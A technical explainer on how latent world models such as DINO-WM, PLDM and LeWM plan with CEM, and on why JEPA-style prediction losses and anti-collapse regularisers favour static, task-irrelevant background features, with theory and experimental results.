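# Slow, irrelevant visual features in latent world models and their effect on planning

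## How an agent plans with a learned latent model

A world model is a neural network that predicts how an agent's actions will change its surroundings. Researchers train it on recorded experience, usually video together with the actions that a robot or simulated agent took. A planning algorithm then uses the model to predict the results of possible actions before the agent carries any of them out. A latent world model predicts vectors instead of pixels. An encoder network turns each camera image into a vector or a set of vectors, called the latent, and a predictor network takes the current latent and an action and outputs the next latent.

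Planning with latents is attractive because a latent can leave out the many details of an image that have no bearing on the task. The usual training procedure does not guarantee that it will. Latents can retain backgrounds, textures and passing distractions while losing the position of the object the agent has to move. Planning then fails even though the physics of the task are unchanged.

Suppose a robot must push a T-shaped block across a wooden table until the scene matches a photograph, called the goal image, which is its only instruction. Five numbers describe the scene fairly well: two for the pusher's position, two for the block's position and one for the block's angle. The camera image, at 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels, contains about 150,000 numbers, most of which record the table's wood grain.

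### One planning step

Suppose the two networks are already trained. The settings below come from *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) and largely follow earlier work.

The encoder first maps the current image $o_1$ and the goal image $o_g$ to latents:

$$z_1 = \mathrm{enc}(o_1), \qquad z_g = \mathrm{enc}(o_g).$$

The planner then draws 300 random action sequences from a Gaussian centred on zero. Each sequence covers 25 time steps and is split into five blocks of five actions, because each call to the predictor advances five time steps. Most of these first candidates are useless, and in many the pusher never touches the block.

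For each candidate, the predictor starts from $z_1$ and runs forward, taking its own output as the next input:

$$\hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(\hat z_t, a_t), \qquad \hat z_1 = z_1.$$

No image appears at any point in this rollout. It ends in a latent $\hat z_H$, the model's estimate of how the encoder would represent the scene after those actions. The planner scores it by the goal cost, the squared distance to the latent of the goal image:

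$$C = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert_2^2.$$

Using the cross-entropy method (CEM), the planner then keeps the 30 candidates with the lowest cost, computes the mean and variance of their actions, and draws 300 new candidates from a Gaussian with that mean and variance. It repeats this up to 30 times on the pushing task and 10 times on the others, then uses the mean of the final distribution as the plan. Thirty rounds require 9,000 candidate sequences and 45,000 calls to the predictor for a single plan.

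The robot executes the plan, the camera takes a new picture, and the robot plans again from that picture. Control engineers call this loop model predictive control. In this setup, the robot carries out all 25 actions before it replans. An episode allows 50 actions, so the robot plans twice per attempt.

Replanning can improve success rates considerably. In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) found that it raised success from 74% with a single CEM plan to 96% on a two-room navigation task, but only from 86% to 90% on a pushing task. They also tried optimising the actions by gradient descent, which reached 28% on the pushing task. In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared CEM with three other optimisers and favoured CEM with Euclidean distance for both simulated navigation and real robot manipulation.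 CEM is not guaranteed to find the best sequence, so a plan may fail because of the search rather than the model.

The planner's only information about the task comes from the goal cost. It receives no reward and no label marking which part of the latent describes the block. The squared distance weights all coordinates equally, so a difference in a coordinate that encodes the table's grain adds as much to the cost as an equal difference in one that encodes the block's angle.

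### Training, and the problem of collapse

The training data are trajectories of images and actions, without rewards. For each pair of consecutive frames the predictor has to hit the latent of the second frame, and the prediction loss measures the miss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \lVert \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \rVert_2^2, \qquad z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t).$$

A model of this kind is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The target $z_{t+1}$ comes from the encoder, which may itself be in training. If it is, the encoder can bring the loss to zero by giving every image the same latent. This failure, called collapse, makes planning impossible because every action sequence then has the same goal cost.

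One way to avoid collapse is to use an encoder already trained on a different objective and keep its weights fixed. The other is to add an anti-collapse regulariser, a loss term that forces the latents in a training batch to spread out. VICReg, a widely used example, penalises any coordinate whose standard deviation across the batch falls below a threshold. It also penalises coordinates that vary together, since they carry redundant information. SIGReg pushes the whole distribution of latents towards a standard Gaussian. It projects the batch onto random directions (1,024 of them in the LeWorldModel experiments) and measures how far each one-dimensional projection departs from a standard bell curve. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, a distribution that matches the target along every direction matches it as a whole.

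Both regularisers control how much the latents vary, but not which features of the scene cause the variation. If every recorded episode took place on a different table, encoding the wood grain could make the latents vary widely across the batch. The grain is also the easiest thing in the image to predict, because it stays fixed within an episode.

### DINO-WM, PLDM and LeWM

Three systems recur in the planning experiments, and they differ mainly in where the encoder comes from.

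In DINO-WM, Zhou and colleagues trained only a predictor on top of a frozen encoder, DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network pretrained on a large collection of images. DINOv2 divides the image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers, so the latent has about 75,000 entries. The grid seems to be important, because success on the pushing task dropped from 90% to 44% when Zhou and colleagues replaced it with DINOv2's single summary vector for the whole image. A frozen encoder cannot collapse while the predictor trains, but it also cannot adapt, so any information its features contain about wood grain remains in the latent.

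PLDM, short for Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model, trains encoder and predictor together. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, gave it a loss with six terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{var}} + \beta \mathcal{L}_{\text{cov}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{time-var}} + \delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{time-sim}} + \omega \mathcal{L}_{\text{IDM}}.$$

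The variance and covariance terms follow VICReg. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{time-var}}$ pushes latents to also vary over time within a trajectory, and its stated purpose is to favour changing information over fixed information. In contrast, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{time-sim}}$ keeps consecutive latents close together. The last term, for inverse dynamics, trains a small network to recover the action from the latents before and after it, which is possible only if the latents capture the action's effect.

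PLDM's original planner also departs from the procedure above. Its cost is the unsquared distance to the goal latent, summed over every step of the rollout, so a plan that gets close early scores better than one that arrives at the last moment. It also replaces CEM with the related method MPPI (model predictive path integral control), which averages all the candidates, with weights that shrink exponentially as the cost rises, instead of keeping only the best ones.

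Published results for "PLDM" do not all use the same loss. In the LeWorldModel paper, Maes and colleagues re-implemented PLDM with seven terms, searched over the weights, and set the inverse-dynamics weight to zero. The training recipe in *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), a shared software platform, keeps inverse dynamics but has no term for variance over time. Both omitted terms would be expected to work against static backgrounds, so a poor PLDM score on a cluttered scene is weak evidence about either term unless the study specifies which version it ran.

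LeWM (LeWorldModel) also learns its encoder from scratch but reduces the loss to two terms, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + 0.1 \cdot \mathrm{SIGReg}$. Its latent is a single vector of 192 numbers, and the whole model has 15 million parameters. It plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, mostly because it has much less to predict.

LeWM, DINO-WM and PLDM all work reasonably well on familiar scenes. Using the same expert data and planning settings, Maes and colleagues measured success on the pushing task at 94% for LeWM, 92% for DINO-WM and 78% for PLDM. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, the figures were 72%, 86% and 62%. Each figure is based on 50 attempts, so the two-point gap between LeWM and DINO-WM on pushing is a single attempt and doesn't show that either is better. The gap to PLDM is more substantial.

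### The benchmark tasks

All the standard tasks specify the goal as an image.

- PushT is the pushing task without the wood: a round agent pushes a T-shaped block on a plain canvas. Both the agent and the block have to match the goal image.
- In TwoRoom, a dot has to travel from one room to a target position in the other through a single door. The original version by Sobal and colleagues counts an attempt as successful if the dot comes within 1.4 pixels of the target, on a 64 by 64 image, in at most 200 steps. DINO-WM's "Wall" task is a close cousin.
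- PointMaze asks for a ball to reach a target in a maze. Actions are forces, so the ball has momentum and the model has to account for its velocity.
- Reacher is an arm with two joints in a plane. In the version that DINO-WM and LeWM use, the whole arm has to take up the target pose; bringing its tip to the right spot is not enough.
- Cube, from a benchmark suite called OGBench, is a three-dimensional scene in which a robot arm picks up a cube and has to place it at a target location.

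The usual evaluation takes a start image from a recorded trajectory and uses the frame 25 steps later as the goal, with a budget of 50 steps. This guarantees that the goal is reachable, but it also means that the start and goal normally show the same background. That would not be true for a robot whose goal image is a photograph taken last week.

### Slow features and irrelevant features

A slow feature, such as the wood grain or the edge of the table, changes little or not at all from one frame to the next. A nuisance feature affects neither how the scene responds to actions nor whether the task succeeds. The control-relevant state consists of the variables that affect either. An exogenous feature evolves independently of the agent's actions and may or may not matter for the task.

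Whether actions can change a feature and whether the feature matters are separate questions. On the wooden table, all four combinations occur.

| | Matters for the response to actions or for success | Matters for neither (nuisance) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions can change it | Position and angle of the block | Scuff marks that the block leaves on the varnish |
| Actions cannot change it (exogenous) | Raised rim of the table, which stops the block | Wood grain |

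The table leaves out speed because features in any of its categories can be slow or fast. The rim and the grain are equally static, yet a planner whose model omits the rim will try to push the block through it. A second robot crossing the tabletop and a television flickering behind it are both exogenous and fast, but the robot is highly relevant and the television is irrelevant. Even the block is still for much of an episode, since it moves only while the pusher touches it. A rule that discarded static features would remove walls, doors and goal zones, and quite possibly the block.

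Whether a visual feature is relevant depends on the task, so it can't be determined from the image alone. PushT scenes contain a green T painted on the canvas, which in earlier versions marked where the block had to go. Zhou and colleagues changed the task so that the goal image alone specifies the target. The green T looks the same but is now only a visual landmark, irrelevant to the task.

A static feature needs to be in the latent only if it differs between episodes. In the original TwoRoom, the wall and door never move, so the predictor can store their location in its weights. In a variant of the Wall task with randomised walls and doors, the latent has to include the layout because the predictor has no other way to locate the opening. DINO-WM reached 82% success on unseen layouts in this variant, compared with 96% with a fixed wall. The same applies to nuisance features. If the same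 table appears in every training image, the latents have no table differences to encode, but they do if each episode has a new table.

### Two ways in which planning fails

The first failure, called feature suppression, happens during training. The encoder uses its limited latent to represent wood grain, leaving little or no room for the block's angle. The latents still vary richly from image to image, so they have not collapsed, and an anti-collapse regulariser's loss may look normal. During planning, the current and goal images may show the same table, so the grain adds little to the goal cost. The plan goes wrong because two scenes with the block at different angles have nearly the same latent. LeWM shows something like a temporary version of this on its ordinary benchmarks. When Maes and colleagues trained a separate network to turn its latents back into images, the images from early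 in training showed the scene's slow features, and the other features appeared later.

Appearance shift, the second failure, happens after training. The latent may represent the block well on every table in the training data. If someone then replaces the table with a darker one, the encoder receives unfamiliar images, and its latents no longer represent the scene in the way the predictor learned, even though the dynamics are unchanged. To test for this, Maes and colleagues alter a colour at the start of an episode and hold it constant throughout, so they can attribute a failure to the new appearance rather than to flicker between frames. Their platform can also alter the size and shape of objects, or friction and mass, but those tests go beyond appearance because such changes can affect how a block moves when pushed.

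A probe, a small network trained to read a variable such as the block's angle from the latents, helps distinguish feature suppression from appearance shift. The probe should do badly even on familiar tables after feature suppression, but only on the new table under appearance shift. However, a good probe score does not guarantee good planning. On TwoRoom, linear probes recovered the agent's position equally well from LeWM and PLDM (a correlation of 0.996 for both), but LeWM still planned worse, which led Maes and colleagues to suspect the dynamics model or the planning procedure.

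The two failures may also call for opposite changes to the training data. Recording episodes on many different tables is the obvious protection against a new table. But it also makes the wood grain constant within each episode and different between episodes, which is when representing the grain most helps an encoder meet its prediction objective.

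## Why a prediction loss rewards features that do not change

In the extreme case, an encoder represents only the wood grain. Sobal and colleagues (2022) showed theoretically in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* that such an encoder can satisfy every term of a JEPA's loss. They then trained JEPAs on a toy scene and found that a fixed background kept the models from representing the one object that moved.

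### An encoder that copies the background

Suppose each episode has its own background of random pixel values, which stays fixed until the episode ends. The encoder copies $D$ of those values into the latent, so that for every frame $t$ of the episode

$$z_t = s, \qquad s \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The predictor ignores the action and returns its input, $\mathrm{pred}(z, a) = z$. The prediction loss is then $\lVert s - s \rVert_2^2 = 0$.

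Written out with its threshold $\gamma$, VICReg's variance term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{D} \sum_{j=1}^{D} \max\!\left(0,\; \gamma - \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_j) + \epsilon}\right).$$

Every episode in the batch has a different background, so $\mathrm{Var}(z_j) = \sigma^2$, and the variance term is zero once $\sigma$ is large enough, which the encoder can always achieve by multiplying the noise by a constant. The covariance term is also zero, apart from chance correlation in a finite batch, because the pixels are independent of one another. The total loss is therefore zero even though the latent contains no information about the robot or the block.

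Ordinary collapse would have failed the variance test, but the background encoder passes. The regulariser compares images across the batch, where the background varies, whereas the prediction loss compares frames within an episode, where the background is constant.

### Contrastive and Gaussian objectives

A contrastive loss prevents collapse by requiring each predicted latent $\hat z$ to be more similar to the correct latent $z^+$ than to a set of wrong ones, the negatives $z^-$. The most common version is InfoNCE:

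$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{s(\hat z, z^+)}}{e^{s(\hat z, z^+)} + \sum_{z^-} e^{s(\hat z, z^-)}},$$

where $s$ measures similarity. Sobal and colleagues used it in the manner of SimCLR, a method from image recognition, taking the negatives from the other episodes in the batch at the same time step. Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola had proved that, as the number of negatives grows without limit, two conditions together minimise this loss. Each prediction has to coincide with its target, and the latents have to spread evenly over the unit sphere. The copied background meets both conditions. The identity predictor makes every prediction exact, and a Gaussian noise vector scaled to length one is equally likely to point in any direction.

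SIGReg's target is a standard Gaussian. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) proposed SIGReg partly because degenerate latents can minimise many earlier anti-collapse criteria. But the background encoder copies noise that is itself a standard Gaussian when $\sigma = 1$, so its latents match SIGReg's target exactly.

The argument also holds for real scenes, where backgrounds such as wood grain are not Gaussian noise. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), a paper on hierarchical world models, proves this assuming that the background varies continuously from one episode to the next and that a single frame is enough to identify it. Under these assumptions, one function can turn the background into a number distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and a second can turn that number into a vector with any chosen distribution. Applied in sequence, the two functions form an encoder whose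 latents are constant within each episode and distributed across episodes exactly as the regulariser requires. The proof covers VICReg, SIGReg and every other regulariser that depends only on the overall distribution of latents. To rule out this encoder, a loss has to compare latents from different times in the same episode.

The theorem requires infinitely many backgrounds. With finitely many, the latents can take only finitely many values, but a normality test on a modest batch will not detect this. If all episodes share one background, the construction fails completely, which is why SIGReg alone is enough on benchmarks with a fixed camera and scene.

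In practice, SIGReg can also impose a small extra penalty on a background encoder. SIGReg tests a batch of latents for normality, and some implementations put all $T$ frames of an episode into the same test. A background encoder gives all $T$ frames the same latent, and a sample with repeated values looks less Gaussian than one with independent values. Zhang and colleagues calculated the expected extra penalty as $\lambda (T-1)\kappa$, where $\lambda$ is SIGReg's weight and $\kappa$ is the test's average value on truly Gaussian data. If each test contains only one frame per episode, the extra penalty is zero.

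### The moving-dot experiment

Sobal and colleagues built a simple scene to test whether training actually reaches this solution. A blurred dot moves inside a square in images of 28 by 28 pixels. Each action is the dot's displacement, at most 0.14 of the square's width, and the dot cannot leave the square. An episode has 17 frames and 16 actions. The training set contained one million episodes, and the latent had 512 coordinates.

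The background was either random pixel noise or a photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. It changed at every frame in one condition and only between episodes in the other. The conditions differed only in how long each background lasted, so the dot was equally hard to see in any single frame.

After training, Sobal and colleagues froze the networks and fitted a linear probe for the dot's position. The model saw only the first frame and predicted the latents through the 16 actions that followed, and the probe read the position from those latents. The error is low only if the encoder encodes the dot's position and the predictor updates it correctly, so a high error alone does not show which of the two failed.

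Every method located the dot well when there was no background and when the background changed at every frame. As the changing noise grew stronger, the two JEPAs, one with VICReg and one with SimCLR's loss, needed no new hyperparameters. Both JEPAs failed when the background was fixed, whether it was noise or a photograph, even though Sobal and colleagues searched 100 hyperparameter settings for each type and level of noise. A model trained to reconstruct the image located the dot against fixed backgrounds up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot. A model with an inverse-dynamics loss succeeded in every condition.

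They also tried a version with three dots and no background noise. Each dot has its own colour channel, so the network can easily tell them apart. The red dot follows the actions. The green dot moves the same way, but the model is not given its actions. The blue dot stays still within each episode, but its position differs between episodes. The errors below are root mean square distances, in units of the square's width.

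| Method | Red dot (follows the actions) | Green dot (hidden actions) | Blue dot (stationary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with SimCLR's loss | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Inverse dynamics | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Supervised training | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

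Both JEPAs favoured the stationary dot. With VICReg, the red dot's position was harder to read than from an untrained network. The SimCLR version may have lost the effect of the actions rather than the two moving dots themselves, although Sobal and colleagues describe it as missing those dots too. Its error of 0.193 is about what a model would score if it encoded roughly where each dot started and ignored the actions. It is also close to the 0.180 that supervised training reaches on the green dot, whose later moves are unpredictable from the first frame.

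The inverse-dynamics model had the opposite problem. It captured the red dot but not the blue one. This would be a serious fault if the blue dot represented a wall or a target.

### Why training picks the background over a predictable dot

The derivation proves that a background encoder reaches the minimum of the loss, but not that training tends to produce one. The moving dot is predictable too, because its next position is its current position plus the action, cut off at the edge of the square. An encoder that stores the dot's position, paired with a predictor that computes the next one, also has zero prediction loss.

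Zhang and colleagues state the general rule. The best achievable prediction loss is zero exactly when the next latent is a function of the current latent and the action:

$$z_{t+1} = \Gamma(z_t, a_t).$$

The background satisfies this with $\Gamma$ equal to the identity, and the dot satisfies it with $\Gamma$ equal to addition. A latent that uses 2 coordinates for the dot and 510 for the background also satisfies it, along with VICReg's other terms, so nothing in the loss requires dropping the dot.

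On real footage, the prediction loss provably favors a fixed background over a partly unpredictable foreground. When a gripper touches an object, or an arm passes behind something, no predictor can foresee exactly what the next frame will look like. Zhang and colleagues proved that the loss is at least as large as the variation in the next latent that would remain if the full current state and the action were known. Encoding the unpredictable parts of the foreground raises this lower bound, while encoding a fixed background does not. In the dot's world, the loss is tied, and the theory does not determine which features are learned.

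The encoder may favour the background over the dot because the background can fill the latent much more easily. The regulariser requires variation in all 512 coordinates. A noise background has 784 independent pixel values, which is more than enough, while the dot's position is only two numbers. An encoder can spread these two numbers over many uncorrelated coordinates, for instance by computing sine waves of increasing frequency from the position, but a tiny error in the predicted position then becomes a large error in the latent. Even then, a smooth encoder cannot turn two numbers into a 512-dimensional Gaussian, because its outputs lie on a two-dimensional surface.

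This explanation is a plausible inference, but the three-dot experiment shows that it can't be complete. The JEPAs favoured the stationary dot over the red one, even though each has only two coordinates and all four numbers fit easily into a 512-dimensional latent. The encoder might have filled the remaining dimensions with ever finer functions of the stationary dot's position, but that wouldn't explain why it didn't do the same with the red dot's position.

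The order in which features become predictable may matter more. Early in training, the predictor has not learned what the actions do, so every movement of the red dot produces a prediction error. The encoder can reduce that error immediately by encoding the dot more weakly. A stationary feature causes no such error, because a predictor that simply returns its input already predicts it correctly. By the time the predictor could have learned to use the actions, the latent may contain little that they affect. None of these experiments tracked the two networks closely enough to confirm this sequence.

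In *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024) analysed the training dynamics of deep linear networks and found that predicting in latent space favours features with high regression coefficients. This offers some support for the idea that a prediction loss rewards unchanging features, because such a feature predicts its own next value with a coefficient of one. But their networks are linear, so the result is at most a guide to what a convolutional encoder does.

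Zhang and colleagues interpret the three-dot errors as following the order their theorem predicts, from the stationary dot to the random one, but the errors fit that order only partly. Under the theorem, the red dot should tie with the blue one because known actions completely determine the red dot's motion. With VICReg, however, the red dot did no better than the green one.

The same outcome appeared in fifteen models trained on DROID, a collection of real robot recordings in which the scene changes every episode. The models used SIGReg at five different weights and no inverse-dynamics term. This version of SIGReg pools frames over time and so penalises a static latent. In all fifteen models, the predictions ended up barely depending on the actions. Replacing the true actions with those of another episode changed the predictions by less than 5%. In the runs that lasted beyond 50 epochs,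 only about 1% of the latents' variance occurred within episodes. Increasing the SIGReg weight sixteenfold delayed this outcome from around epoch 13 to around epoch 57 but did not prevent it. These runs confirm that training finds this solution, but they don't explain what breaks the tie in the dot example, because real footage favours the background anyway.

*Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) points out that a fixed background adds nothing to the prediction error, while a background that changes every frame adds all of its randomness. When several predictable features compete, it also matters how each one affects the predictability of the others.

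### The same preference in dynamical systems theory

Ruiz-Morales, Vanoost and colleagues (2026) arrived at static features from a different question in *Koopman Invariants as Drivers of Emergent Time-Series Clustering in Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*. They studied why JEPAs trained on time series tend to group the series by type without labels. Their model has no actions, and their theory assumes a linear predictor, a matrix $M$.

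The Koopman operator $K$ takes any function of the current observation and returns its expected value $\Delta$ steps later:

$$(K f)(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[ f(x_{t+\Delta}) \mid x_t = x \right].$$

If $K f = f$, the function $f$ has eigenvalue one, and its expected future value equals its present value. Ruiz-Morales and colleagues assume that the data come from a finite number of regimes and that no trajectory moves from one regime to another. For example, if episodes take place on ten different tables, each table is a regime. The indicator of a regime, which equals 1 inside it and 0 elsewhere, is then constant along every trajectory and so has eigenvalue one.

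With encoder $f$, the prediction loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert M f(x_t) - (K f)(x_t) \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert (K f)(x_t) - f(x_{t+\Delta}) \rVert_2^2.$$

The left term measures how far the predictor's output is from the expected next latent. The right term is randomness that no predictor can remove. Both terms are zero when the encoder outputs regime indicators and $M$ acts as the identity on them.

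To test this, they generated 10,000 sequences for each of 18 kinds of waveform, such as sine waves, square waves and trends. They then grouped the latents into 18 clusters and measured purity, the share of sequences that belong to the most common kind in their cluster. Purity was 65% for a JEPA and 39% for an autoencoder with the same encoder architecture. A separate model used a linear predictor whose matrix started as the identity, and after training the matrix was still within 2.3% of the identity.

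That last number is weaker evidence than it looks. A predictor that started from random values reached the same low loss with a very different matrix, because the encoder can mix the coordinates of the latent and the predictor can adjust to the mixture. Features other than regimes can also reach zero loss. The phase of a noiseless sine wave does, since a fixed rotation predicts it perfectly, and so does a constant latent, since this idealised loss has no anti-collapse term. Under the theorem, as with the dot, static features are one of several perfect solutions.

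A prediction loss's preference for unchanging features is useful for sorting waveforms by type, because the type, or regime, stays fixed within each waveform. For a robot pushing a block, the same preference produces an encoder that recognises the table very well, which does little to help the robot plan the push.

### Slowness as a goal

Laurenz Wiskott and Terrence Sejnowski published slow feature analysis, a method that looks for slow features on purpose, in 2002, long before JEPAs. As *Linear Dimensionality Reduction* (2014) explains, the method starts from the observation that the pixels of a film can change rapidly while the identity, pose or position of the object in it changes much more slowly. A slowly varying function of the pixels may therefore contain information about the object.

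*How slow is slow?* (2009) gives the formal problem for a single output $y(t) = g(x(t))$:

$$\text{minimise } \langle \dot y^2 \rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle y \rangle = 0, \quad \langle y^2 \rangle = 1.$$

The angle brackets denote averages over time. The unit-variance condition rules out the trivial solution of a constant output. When there are several outputs, *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features* (2021) also requires them to be uncorrelated.

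A JEPA with VICReg and an identity predictor solves almost the same problem as slow feature analysis. Its prediction loss becomes $\lVert z_{t+1} - z_t \rVert_2^2$, which is $\dot y^2$ in discrete time, and the variance and covariance terms replace the constraints. The important difference is that slow feature analysis computes variance over time, while VICReg computes it across a batch of episodes. A background that never changes during one long recording has no variance over time, so it fails the slow feature analysis constraint. In VICReg, the background differs between episodes, so it has variance across the batch and satisfies the variance term. Slow feature analysis would also accept the background if its recording were spliced together from many short ones with different backgrounds.

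van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, brought the preference for slowness into modern deep learning, along with the InfoNCE loss. They argued that predicting further ahead makes a model give up local detail for "slow features" such as phonemes in speech or objects in images, which they considered more interesting. On recorded speech this worked. When the model predicted two steps ahead, or 20 milliseconds, a linear classifier could identify the current speech sound from the model's representation 28.5% of the time. At twelve steps the figure was 64.6%.

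In speech, the speaker's voice stays constant throughout a recording while the phonemes change. Like the wood grain, the voice is irrelevant when the task is to recognise sounds. The same representation was enough to identify the speaker among 251 people with 97.4% accuracy.

In their comparison of negatives, accuracy on speech sounds was 64.6% with negatives from all recordings in the batch, 57.3% when the current recording was left out, and 65.2% when only the current recording was used. *An Unsupervised Autoregressive Model for Speech Representation Learning* (2019) explains that if all the candidates come from the same speaker, recognising the voice does not help to pick out the correct one, so the model has to learn the sounds. *Learning Robust and Multilingual Speech Representations* (2020) takes all its negatives from the same audio signal.

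### Negatives from the same trajectory

Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, tested the same change on video. They also replaced the choice between fixed and changing noise with a continuous scale. At every pixel, the noise departs from its average by an amount $e_t$, which mixes the previous frame's departure with a fresh random one, $r_t$:

$$e_t = \alpha\, e_{t-1} + \sqrt{1 - \alpha^2}\; r_t.$$

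The correlation time, $\tau = -1/\ln \alpha$, is roughly the number of frames over which a noise pattern persists. At $\alpha = 0$ the pattern is new in every frame, and at $\alpha = 1$ it stays fixed for the whole trajectory.

The experiments used two quite different systems. The first paired the moving dot with the SimCLR-style JEPA of Sobal and colleagues. The second paired real footage of a rigid pendulum (1,000 training clips of 60 frames each) with DySIB, an information-bottleneck model that predicts each pair of frames from the previous pair.

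With negatives from other trajectories, both systems failed under fixed noise. In the dot system, the error rose steadily with $\tau$ and levelled off near the level of random guessing. Longer trajectories didn't help. The transition came when $\tau$ was about equal to the trajectory length $T$, whatever $T$ was, and the worst error remained near chance at the strongest noise. Gulati and Nemenman gave the pendulum model a latent with only two coordinates so that they could plot it. Without noise, the latents formed a ring, and the position on the ring followed the pendulum's angle. Fixed noise broke the ring into separate clusters, one for each clip.

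They then kept the same loss but took the negatives from other times in the same trajectory. With this change, the failure under fixed noise disappeared. On both systems, the error followed that of a network trained directly on the correct answers, and the pendulum's ring reappeared.

In the dot experiment, the error still peaked when the noise's correlation time $\tau$ was close to the trajectory length $T$. Such noise persists long enough to help prediction but changes enough within the trajectory to distinguish one frame from another, much as the dot does. The error hardly rose with weak noise but rose considerably with strong noise. Longer trajectories shrank the peak but never removed it completely. The excess error over the supervised network fell roughly as a power of $T$, a rate for which Gulati and Nemenman have no theory.

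Mutual information explains why such a small change has so large an effect. InfoNCE gives a lower bound on the information that a prediction $\hat Z_t$ carries about the true latent $Z_t$:

$$I(Z_t; \hat Z_t) \ge \log N - \mathcal{L},$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates, including the correct one. The choice of negatives determines what this information is conditional on. Negatives from other trajectories at the same time step give $I(Z_t; \hat Z_t \mid t)$. Negatives from the same trajectory give $I(Z_t; \hat Z_t \mid \text{trajectory})$.

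When the candidates come from $N$ different trajectories, an encoder that stores only a fixed background can identify the correct one. The loss approaches zero, the bound approaches its ceiling of $\log N$, and storing the dot as well would gain almost nothing. When the candidates are the $T$ frames of a single trajectory, they all share the same background, so they all get the same score and the loss is $\log T$, the same as random guessing. For 17 frames that is about 2.8, and the encoder can lower it only by storing something that changes during the trajectory.

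The method removes everything constant within a trajectory, whether or not a planner needs it. In a maze whose walls move only between episodes, the layout is as static as the wood grain, and negatives from the same trajectory do not directly train the encoder to store it. The encoder might still keep the layout if it helped predict the agent's movements, but Gulati and Nemenman did not test such a case. Their scenes contain nothing static that a planner would need.

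The paper lists further limits. Each trajectory has to cover a good part of the system's possible states, since a pendulum that hardly swings provides little to contrast. If a periodic motion repeats within a trajectory, the loss may push apart two latents that represent the same physical state. Both test systems have very simple states. The study also measured probe error, not planning performance, and for the dot it reported the lowest error among 50 hyperparameter settings, a choice that requires knowing the true positions.

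Neither LeWM nor PLDM has negatives to replace, which is the largest gap. Gulati and Nemenman say it is an open question whether the idea carries over to losses without negatives. The nearest equivalent is to reward change over time directly, and PLDM's term for variance over time is one way to do this. Zhang and colleagues tried another on DROID, adding a loss term that favours large differences between consecutive latents. This kept the predictor responsive to the actions, which no regulariser on the overall distribution had done. However, none of the resulting models planned better than a robot that stays still, and all were far behind a model trained with inverse dynamics.

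Their analysis suggests why by comparing the unpredictable part of each feature's frame-to-frame change with the total change. The ratio is zero for an arm that moves exactly as commanded and one half for noise that changes independently at every frame. The new term can favour the arm over the background and still reject the noise only if the arm's ratio is clearly lower than the noise's. In their working DROID model, the measured ratio for the encoded features was 0.51.

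## Which features win when the latent cannot hold them all

A street scene contains far more than a latent of a few hundred numbers can store, so training has to leave something out. In most explanations, whether a feature is kept depends on that feature alone. Sobal and colleagues described JEPAs as focusing on slow features. Others say a JEPA keeps the features that are easiest to predict from their own past. Either way, one could rank the features of a scene, and the latent would keep them from the top of the list until it was full.

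The linear theory in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* ranks features by their regression coefficients. Levy and colleagues point out that such theories assume linear networks and features that evolve independently, so that one feature's current value carries no information about another's next value. Robot scenes constantly break the independence assumption. For example, the pusher's position helps predict the block's position in the next frame.

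### Choosing a set instead of ranking features

Levy and colleagues propose comparing whole sets of features. Let $S$ be a set, $Y_t(S)$ the values of its features at time $t$, and $X_t$ the complete image. A regulariser such as SIGReg prescribes the distribution of the latents, and at a given numerical precision this also fixes their entropy, the number of bits they carry. A set is feasible if some encoder can represent all of it and its values have exactly that entropy. Levy and colleagues prove that an ideally trained encoder represents a feasible set with the most information about its own future:

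$$S^\star \in \underset{S \text{ feasible}}{\arg\max}\; I\big(Y_t(S);\, Y_{t+1}(S)\big).$$

They call this set the predictive closure.

The proof compares encoders that match the prescribed distribution. They all have the same regularisation loss, so only the prediction loss separates them. Suppose the best predictor's errors are Gaussian, with variance $\sigma$ in each of the latent's $k$ coordinates. The prediction loss is then $k\sigma$, and the entropy of the next latent given the current one is $\frac{k}{2}\log(2\pi e\sigma)$, up to a constant for rounding. A lower loss therefore means a lower value of this entropy and, because the latent's total entropy is fixed, more mutual information between consecutive latents. The latent and the full set of features readable from it determine each other, so the result also holds for features. If the errors are not Gaussian, minimising the loss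 maximises only a lower bound on the mutual information.

With the entropy fixed, maximising this information is the same as minimising the uncertainty that remains about the set's next values. Levy and colleagues split that uncertainty in two:

$$\underbrace{H\big(Y_{t+1}(S) \mid X_t\big)}_{\text{aleatoric uncertainty}} \;+\; \underbrace{I\big(X_t;\, Y_{t+1}(S) \mid Y_t(S)\big)}_{\text{predictive leakage}}.$$

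Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for an observer who sees the whole current image. Predictive leakage is information about the feature set's future that is in the current image but missing from the set.

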